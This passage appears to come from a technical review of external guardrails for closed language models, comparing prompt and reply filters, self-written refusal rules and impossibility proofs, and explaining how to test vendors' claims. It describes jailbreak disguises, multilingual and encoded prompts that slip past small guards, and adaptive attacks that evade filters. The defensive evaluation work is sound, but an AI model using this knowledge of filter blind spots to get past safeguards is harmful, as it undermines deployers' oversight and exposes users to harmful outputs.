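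Hu and Hooi propose a system that starts with no rules and writes them as attacks succeed. Each rule describes the disguise an attack uses, not its harmful subject. One rule, for instance, tells the model to refuse operational instructions when a request uses several layers of fictional characters. A rule learned from a request about hacking can also stop a request about weapons that uses the same disguise.

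A language model first labels the type of disguise in each prompt, or chooses "benign" if it finds none. The software retrieves up to two matching rules, and the language model is called again to choose between a normal answer, a mild refusal and a strict refusal. The protected model then answers under instructions that reflect this decision. A judge rates the reply for harm from 1 to 10. If the rating is at least 7 and the label was not "benign", the system writes a new rule.

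The test applied four families of attacks to requests from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, starting each family with an empty memory. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the four families. AutoDefense, the comparison in the third row, uses several language-model agents to check replies but keeps no memory.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini-3-Flash-Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
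| None | 32.3% | 37.9% | 17.4% |
| Fixed safety instruction | 30.4% | 31.9% | 15.7% |
| AutoDefense | 13.7% | 15.0% | 5.2% |
| Self-written rules | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The reduction is large on all three models, including the closed one, but it is less clear how much of it comes from the memory. AegisLLM, another system that judges each request without memory of earlier ones, averaged 2.0% on Qwen2.5-7B, almost as low as the 1.6% for self-written rules. The test also suits a system with memory, because it presents attacks one family at a time and each family reuses the same disguise.

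Hu and Hooi state that the defence remains robust when an attacker combines several disguises, but they give no figures. Refusals of the safe prompts in XSTest rose from 3.6% with an empty memory to 9.6% after the system had been exposed to all four families, although they claim that refusals of harmless requests do not increase as the memory grows. They attribute the rise to the labelling step, which wrongly labelled phrases such as "kill a process" as attacks.

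The system makes about three times as many model calls as an unprotected model but takes only 1.43 times as long, perhaps because the labelling and decision calls each return a single line. The call count appears to leave out the judge, which rates every reply in the published algorithm and would require a fourth call.

The published algorithm returns a reply to the user even when the judge has flagged it as harmful, and uses the flagged reply only to write a rule for next time. A deployer's software could withhold that reply. When the decision is a strict refusal, the software could also send a fixed refusal itself instead of asking the protected model to refuse, which would save a call and remove the risk that the model ignores the instruction.

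### Tuning a filter without access to the model

All these systems have settings, such as thresholds and the wording of instructions, that somebody has to choose. Abdulkadir treats them as hyperparameters, the settings that developers adjust by trial and error when they train a model. His experiment combined four optional safety reminders with three filter modes, which gives 2⁴ × 3 = 48 configurations. For each one he measured malware requests that succeeded (M), jailbreaks that succeeded (J), harmless prompts with replies that a classifier labelled harmful (B), and delay (D). He then looked for the lowest value of

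score = 0.4 · M + 0.4 · J + 0.1 · B + 0.1 · D

with all four measures normalised. The weights are a choice about the product, and a deployer that worries more about delay than malware could change them.

Testing every configuration on 50 prompts of each kind took 7,200 prompts. Optuna, a program that uses earlier results to decide what to try next, ran 24 trials with ten prompts of each kind, or 720 prompts. Retesting the best five configurations on all 50 prompts of each kind took another 750. The search found settings about as good as the best from the full test in roughly an eighth of the time.

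With only ten prompts, a chance result on one of them could decide which combination of reminders looks best. If the rates enter the score unchanged, one more successful malware request out of ten raises it by 0.04. With the "mild" filter on, malware success ranged only from 38% to 48% across the combinations, which is also a difference of 0.04 in the score.

The names of the filter modes are also misleading, because the "strict" filter replaces fewer replies than the "mild" one. The mild filter replaces a reply when the classifier's score is at least 0.5, and the strict filter only when it is at least 0.8.

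A larger problem is that one classifier was both filter and judge, which may explain why jailbreak success never fell below 88%. The classifier scored each reply together with its prompt, and the mild filter replaced every reply that scored 0.5 or more with a fixed refusal. If the evaluation used the same cut-off, the remaining "successes" must have been refusals that the classifier marked as harmful because of the prompt beside them. Abdulkadir acknowledges the bias but does not state the cut-off for the evaluation. The experiment shows that a deployer can search for settings through an API alone, but the deployer needs a separate judge to know whether they work.

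The deployer would also have to repeat the search for each new version of the model, which would take 1,470 requests at the scale of this experiment.

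## What is lost by working from outside, and how to test a filter

A filter that works with any model cannot use the protected model's internal computations, so it is slower and more expensive to run than a detector inside the model, and sometimes less accurate.

### Reading the text a second time

The protected model has to process a prompt in order to answer it. A separate guard processes the same text again from the beginning, and an output filter then has to read the reply. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) adds up the delays as

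L = T_prompt + T_model + T_reply + 2 · T_network

where T_prompt and T_reply are the times the two filters take, and T_network is the time lost each time the software calls a filter on another machine. If the filters take 0.2 and 0.3 seconds, the model 2 seconds and each network call 0.05 seconds, the user waits 2.6 seconds instead of 2. The same paper cites delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different guards.

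Much of this spread probably depends on how much text a guard generates. The guard in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) returns a single token, allow or block, so nearly all its running time goes to processing the input. At 5 to 50 requests per second, its median time was 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90% of calls finished within about 60 milliseconds. These figures exclude network time and apply to texts of at most 4,096 tokens. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a guard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools. This guard generates about 196 tokens per check and takes 0.6 seconds. Tasks average 4.22 checks, which together take 2.53 seconds, or 7% of the total task time.

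Running the guard alongside the model can hide this delay. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that none of the guardrails it tested added delay, because each verdict was ready before the model had finished a 200-token reply. One of them, Llama Guard, used a second graphics processor and about 140 GiB of extra memory when it ran separately. The tests used encrypted text, which takes far more memory and time to process than plain text, so these figures don't apply to ordinary products. But a guard that runs in parallel always uses extra computation, even when the user notices no delay.

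For a large closed model, this extra computation is modest. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) reports that its guard needed less than 5% of the inference time of the models it advised, which had only 7 and 8 billion weights. When this guard flags a prompt, the model receives an explanation and has to run a second time. If the guard flags a share h of all prompts, the average cost relative to the unprotected model is therefore at most about

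1 + 0.05 + h

or 1.06 if it flags 1% of them. A provider's probe needs much less computation than this, while a video filter such as T2VShield can take 17 seconds per video. For a chat product, though, cost alone is rarely a good reason to do without a filter.

### Prompts that the model understands and the guard does not

Most guard models are small because a large one would be slow and expensive. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama Guard 4, which is much smaller than models such as GPT-5. A small guard, like a small surrogate model, will probably let through a harmful request that only the larger model can interpret.

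Testing guards in different languages is a simple way to show this capability gap. Wang and colleagues ran 315 harmful requests in Bengali through several guards. Prompt Guard let all of them through, and Llama Guard let through 95%. WildGuard, an open guard model that can judge both prompts and replies, let through 80%. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, let through 35%.

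Whether these misses cause harm depends on the protected model. Without any guard, the Bengali requests succeeded 4.4% of the time on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 25.4% on Vicuna-13B. A current closed model probably understands Bengali better than either, which would make a harmful answer more useful, but it may also be better at refusing. *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guard models, reports that encoding a prompt also makes harm harder for guards to detect.

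One remedy is a stronger guard, which could be another company's closed model. A cascade would make this affordable by sending the guard only the prompts that a cheaper classifier flags, but the gap can reappear if that classifier misses harmful prompts. A deployer that serves many languages may have to send prompts in some of them straight to the stronger guard.

### What the theory of filtering proves

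Some researchers have tried to prove that filters must fail, however well developers train them. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes syntactic rules, which match a pattern such as a forbidden word, from semantic rules, which depend on what a text means or does. It presents two formal arguments against semantic rules.

The first concerns programs. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a particular property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Only some programs are malicious, so no filter can separate malicious programs from harmless ones without ever making a mistake. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply in practice, because real computers have limited memory and real prompts have limited length, but they point to virus detection as evidence that the problem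 is still hard.

Their other argument also covers texts of limited length. Suppose a filter allows text A and forbids text B. If the model can rewrite any text in a code that the user knows how to reverse, then A might be B in coded form. The two texts would then mean the same to that user, so a consistent filter would have to forbid A as well. Since this applies to every allowed text, the filter must either forbid everything or allow everything.

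The proof assumes that the model can apply any code correctly and that the filter cannot know which code the user is using. Real models make mistakes with complicated codes, as Glukhov and colleagues admit, though software tools can help. Cunningham and colleagues found that disguises can also make a model's answers less accurate. A filter that reads the prompt as well as the reply might recognise the instructions for the code. Most importantly, the proof concerns a filter that never makes a mistake, so it doesn't limit the share of real attacks that an imperfect filter can stop.

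Glukhov and colleagues also note that several harmless answers can add up to a harmful one, which checking each answer separately will not reveal. They recommend treating misuse as a security problem, with measures such as access controls and user monitoring. A later conference version, *Position* (2024), also covers the difficulty of verifying what an output means and threats made up of several parts.

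Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, base their proof on the capability gap itself. They use time-lock puzzles, which a person can create quickly but which take a fixed, much longer time to solve. The solution to their puzzle is

f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret prime numbers, r is a random number, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Anyone who does not know the primes has to square r t times in a row, and using more processors does not help. The creator knows the primes p and q and can first reduce the exponent to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

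If p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n is 77. A solver has to square ten times to reach the answer, 16. The creator divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, takes the remainder, 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16 directly. Real puzzles use enormous numbers, so the difference in effort is vast.

Ball and colleagues prove that, if such puzzles exist, there is a model that a much faster prompt filter cannot protect. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there are harmful prompts that the filter cannot distinguish from the harmless ones, because each contains a locked request that the model, but not the filter, has enough time to unlock.

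The model in this proof was specially constructed to look for puzzles and solve them. The 2025 version acknowledges that the model's behaviour may be "contrived". The 2026 version argues that one counterexample is enough because an external filter is supposed to work on every model. This is a good argument against a vendor's guarantee of protection for all models, but a deployer needs a filter for only one or two particular models, and the proof does not establish that those models behave like the constructed one.

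To show that the theory matters in practice, Ball and colleagues tested two small guards on 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% and ShieldGemma 79%. These failures don't show a computational barrier, since better-trained guards might have caught many of the same prompts. In most cases, the guards missed more prompts when reading them took extra work, which fits the theory better.

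The proof also does not cover prompt filters with about as much computing power as the model. The 2025 version objects that such a filter would itself need to be made safe. That is a serious problem for someone who distrusts all powerful models, but a less serious one for a deployer, whose filter only has to return a verdict and does not interact directly with the user.

For output filters, Ball and colleagues prove a stronger result that holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The result applies only to harm that the filter cannot calculate from the text. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Many deployers mainly want to block harm of this easier kind, such as a pharmacy assistant recommending a dose.

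Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to a model's architecture and weights. Their theorems show only that filters without this access can fail in the worst case, not that a probe or any other internal defence would succeed.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a product receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of harmful requests and has a false positive rate of 0.5% flags 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, it flags about 500 harmless requests, and 16% of its alarms are correct.

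In general, the share of correct alarms is

r · b / (r · b + f · (1 − b))

where r is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, f is the false positive rate, and b is the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful. *StepShield* (2026) works this out for a language model that looks for agents acting against their instructions. The detector catches 95.4% of such cases and has a false positive rate of 5.6%. In the test data, 8.1% of cases were harmful, so 60% of its alarms were correct. With the base rate of the invented product, one in 10,000, only about one alarm in 590 would be correct, and the detector would wrongly flag about 56,000 requests.

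False alarms also add up for each user. If errors are independent, someone who sends 20 harmless requests a month has a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and a 1% chance at 0.05%. In reality, errors tend to affect the same people repeatedly.

The best way to reduce false positives is to check flagged requests again before blocking them. In the invented case, a stronger classifier would check the roughly 5,100 flagged requests. If it confirmed 95% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones, about 90 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones would remain flagged. The overall false positive rate would fall from 0.5% to 0.025%, but five more harmful requests would be missed. The real improvement would be smaller because the two classifiers will often make the same mistakes.

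The acceptable false-alarm rate also depends on what happens after an alarm. Being asked to rephrase a question is a minor annoyance, but a customer whose account is suspended may leave. A deployer could therefore set a low threshold for asking users to rephrase and a much higher one for suspending accounts.

### Context that the filter does not receive

*Safety Beyond the Interface* criticises guard models for checking inputs and outputs but "nothing in between". When the model is closed, what a deployer's guard misses includes most of the model's reasoning. *TRACE* tests guards separately on prompts, reasoning and final replies, but a deployer that gets no reasoning text can use a guard only on the prompts and replies.

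Losing access to the model's hidden reasoning matters less for a simple chat product than for an agent, because the chat user does not see the reasoning either. Harmful details that appear in the reasoning but not in the reply never reach the user. The reasoning is more useful for checking agents, where it could reveal the purpose of an action that looks harmless.

The deployer can still give the filter earlier turns of the conversation, but the filter may not use that context well. Wang and colleagues tested 600 multi-turn attacks on Llama-3, and 22.7% succeeded without a guard. With guards that read both the dialogue and the reply, the success rate was 22.3% for Llama Guard, 14.8% for WildGuard and 10.7% for GuardReasoner.

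Many products also add documents to the prompt, such as pages from a company handbook. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tests whether these additions change a guard's verdict by calculating

flip rate = share of queries with different verdicts with and without the documents

A deployer can run this test on a prompt filter without calling the closed model. If the flip rate is high, the filter could check the user's message separately from the documents.

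More context can reduce false alarms but also make attacks harder to detect. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tests guards for models that control robots or simulated bodies. When a guard called EMBGuard received the camera image as well as the text of the planned action, its false positive rate fell from 26.8% to 18.1%. The agent then completed 50.7% of its harmless tasks, up from 45.2%. But the paper attributes the improvement to a weaker safety signal, which also let more attacks through.

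### Refusals that the filter did not cause

A closed model already refuses many harmful requests, and its provider may run additional filters that the deployer cannot inspect. If a product with an external filter stops 95% of attacks, the provider's own safeguards may be responsible for most of that figure. The deployer needs to know what portion of the refusals comes from the external filter, which the subtitle of *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) calls a guardrail's "own share".

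*ConceptGuard* (2025) handles this by recording both whether the filter blocks each prompt and whether the model refuses it. The following invented results for 1,000 jailbreak prompts show why both measurements are necessary.

| | Provider refuses | Provider gives a harmful answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| Filter allows | 350 | 50 | 400 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

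The filter blocks 60% of the 1,000 prompts, and the complete product stops 95%, but neither figure measures what the deployer gains from the filter. The filter reduces the number of successful attacks from 150 to 50, which lowers the attack success rate from 15% to 5%. It therefore stops two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The provider would have refused the other 500 prompts that the filter blocks.

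A different filter might block 800 of the same 1,000 prompts but only 20 of the 150 dangerous ones. Its block rate of 80% looks better, yet the attack success rate would be 13%. If its errors were independent of the provider's, the rate would be only 3% (20% of 15%). The filter mostly blocks attacks that the provider already stops and misses most of those the provider misses.

To fill in such a table, the tester sends every prompt to the closed model without the filter, stores the replies, and then runs the filter on the stored prompts and replies. The model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the tester should send each prompt several times. For harmless prompts, a similar table shows how many unnecessary refusals the filter adds to the provider's own.

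The tester should collect all the replies in the same period. If they tested the unprotected model in spring and the protected one in autumn, they could mistake a change the provider made in summer for an effect of the filter. The tester should also arrange the test with the provider, because hundreds of jailbreaks from one account look like misuse.

The name of a measure also needs checking. In *ConceptGuard*, ASR stands for "attack safety rate", the share of unsafe prompts that the model itself blocks, so a high value is good, unlike a high attack success rate.

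### Thirteen set-ups compared

Wang and colleagues compared guardrails on security (stopping attacks), efficiency (low delay and memory use) and utility (few false alarms). They tested nine guardrails in 13 set-ups against nine attack methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful only if the reply got a 5.

The table gives the average attack success rate over the nine methods. The overall rank is for Llama-3 and combines all the criteria. SelfDefend uses a second language model to check the prompt while the protected model works on it. The second model can look directly for harmful parts or summarise the user's intention first.

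| Guardrail | Needs internals | ASR, Llama-3 | ASR, Vicuna | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.7% | 64.9% | – |
| GuardReasoner on prompts | No | 13.5% | 15.6% | 13 |
| GuardReasoner on replies | No | 14.1% | 19.2% | 11 |
| WildGuard on prompts | No | 14.3% | 18.5% | 6 |
| Gradient Cuff | Yes | 14.8% | 41.1% | 5 |
| SelfDefend, intention | No | 15.0% | 19.9% | 3 |
| WildGuard on replies | No | 15.8% | 22.5% | 4 |
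| SelfDefend, direct | No | 16.0% | 24.0% | 8 |
| Prompt Guard | No | 16.3% | 34.3% | 1 |
| GradSafe | Yes | 22.4% | 63.9% | 10 |
| Llama Guard on replies | No | 22.5% | 50.3% | 2 |
| Llama Guard on prompts | No | 22.7% | 50.6% | 7 |
| Perplexity filter | No | 23.9% | 57.0% | 9 |
| SmoothLLM | No | 30.3% | 53.7% | 12 |

On average, neither white-box method beat the best black-box ones. Gradient Cuff came close on Llama-3, where it was the best defence against two of the nine attack methods, the set of Bengali requests and an adaptive attack over several turns. The adaptive attack succeeded 64% of the time against Gradient Cuff and at least 85% against every other guardrail. On Vicuna, it succeeded 93% of the time against Gradient Cuff, and seven black-box set-ups had a better average than Gradient Cuff. GradSafe stopped almost nothing on Vicuna.

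Wang and colleagues attribute these declines to Vicuna's weaker safety training, on which both white-box methods depend. GuardReasoner's results changed much less between the two models. This supports the case for external filters, but the comparison included only two white-box methods, both from 2024, no closed models, and no probes like those Anthropic and Google have built.

On Vicuna, Gradient Cuff blocked all 315 Bengali requests, but it may have been reacting to the language rather than the harmful content. The harmless test prompts were in English, so the test doesn't show whether it would block harmless Bengali requests too.

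GuardReasoner, the strongest guardrail, used the most memory and had some of the longest delays, while most of the others added no more than half a second. Each guard was generally faster at checking prompts than replies, and some prompt checks saved time.

Wang and colleagues measured false alarms on 805 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmless prompts that look toxic. Gradient Cuff wrongly flagged 8.3% of the ordinary instructions, the highest rate on that set. The direct version of SelfDefend wrongly flagged 22.1% of the toxic-looking prompts. WildGuard flagged more than 10% of those prompts when it read only the prompt, but fewer than 5% when it also read the reply.

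Wang and colleagues ranked the filters by scaling five measures from 0 to 1 and averaging them with equal weights. Buyers have different priorities, so this overall rank should not decide a purchase. GuardReasoner, when applied to prompts, stopped the most attacks but ranked last because of its cost and false alarms. A bank might accept those drawbacks more readily than a free chat service would.

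One of the five measures, the share of attacks that pass the guardrail, also makes reply filters look better when the model itself refuses. It counts every harmful prompt that a prompt filter allows, even if the model then refuses, but only the harmful replies that a reply filter allows. Llama Guard let 70.4% of attacks pass as a prompt filter and 22.5% as a reply filter, yet the final attack success rates on Llama-3 were almost identical. As a reply filter, Llama Guard still came second overall, although it lowered the attack success rate by only 1.2 percentage points.

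A filter's results can depend heavily on the model it protects. Prompt Guard, which ranked first, let through about 60% of attacks on both models, but more than twice as many succeeded on Vicuna as on Llama-3, because Llama-3 refused most of the attacks that got through and Vicuna did not.

SmoothLLM made Llama-3 less safe on average, mostly because the success rate of one set of multi-turn attacks rose from 22.7% to 89.3%. A similar increase occurred on Vicuna. Wang and colleagues do not explain these increases, which may come from a fault in how the test applied SmoothLLM to conversations.

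### Testing a claim of model-agnostic protection

A vendor who claims that a model-agnostic filter protects any model should test it on several closed models from different companies and report the exact version and date of each. The filter's settings should stay the same throughout. If the vendor chose a new threshold for each model, customers will have to do so too.

Testing guardrails on more than one model can show which results hold across models. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* uses GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2. The guardrails ranked the same from fastest to slowest with both models, but the three slowest caused a much larger relative delay with DeepSeek. A deployer could therefore have used the GPT-4o results to choose the fastest guardrail, but not to predict the delay with DeepSeek. Because providers replace their models, deployers should repeat the main tests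 with each new version.

The harmless prompts deserve as much care as the attacks. A filter that blocks everything would stop every attack, so *0%, 45%, or 99%* subtracts one rate from the other:

discrimination = share of harmful prompts blocked − share of harmless prompts blocked

For two text-only guards, this difference was similar with ordinary harmless prompts, at 87 and 80 percentage points. It fell to 22 and 71 points with harmless prompts chosen to be difficult, a much larger gap between the guards. When the requests arrived through a channel other than text, both guards allowed all 300 prompts, harmful and harmless, so the difference was zero. A product that accepts images or files therefore needs a separate test for each type of input.

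Showing that a filter has a low false positive rate requires a large test. If the filter flags none of n harmless requests, we can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.05%, a test therefore needs about 6,000 harmless requests with no false alarms. In the test of GuardrailAgent described earlier, Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged about one prompt in 1,000. That result is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.56%, or 5,600 false alarms per million harmless requests. A deployer's own logs, with personal data removed, are the best source of realistic requests in the numbers needed.

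Attackers can still defeat many filters by adapting to them, and *Safety Beyond the Interface* cites evasion rates of up to 100% against commercial systems. Testing a filter on a fixed list of old jailbreaks therefore shows little about how well it would stop such attackers, especially if the vendor trained it on similar jailbreaks. A better test lets skilled people study the filter's responses and change their approach. The vendor should report how many attempts these testers made and how long they worked, because finding no successful attack in an hour is much weaker evidence than finding none in 1,000 hours.

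The vendor should also report how much delay the filter adds and how much it costs to run under realistic conditions. The average delay can be low even when a minority of requests are slow, so the 90th or 99th percentile is more useful. The figures should cover long prompts, busy periods and network time, and the running cost should include any other models the filter calls and any replies it discards.
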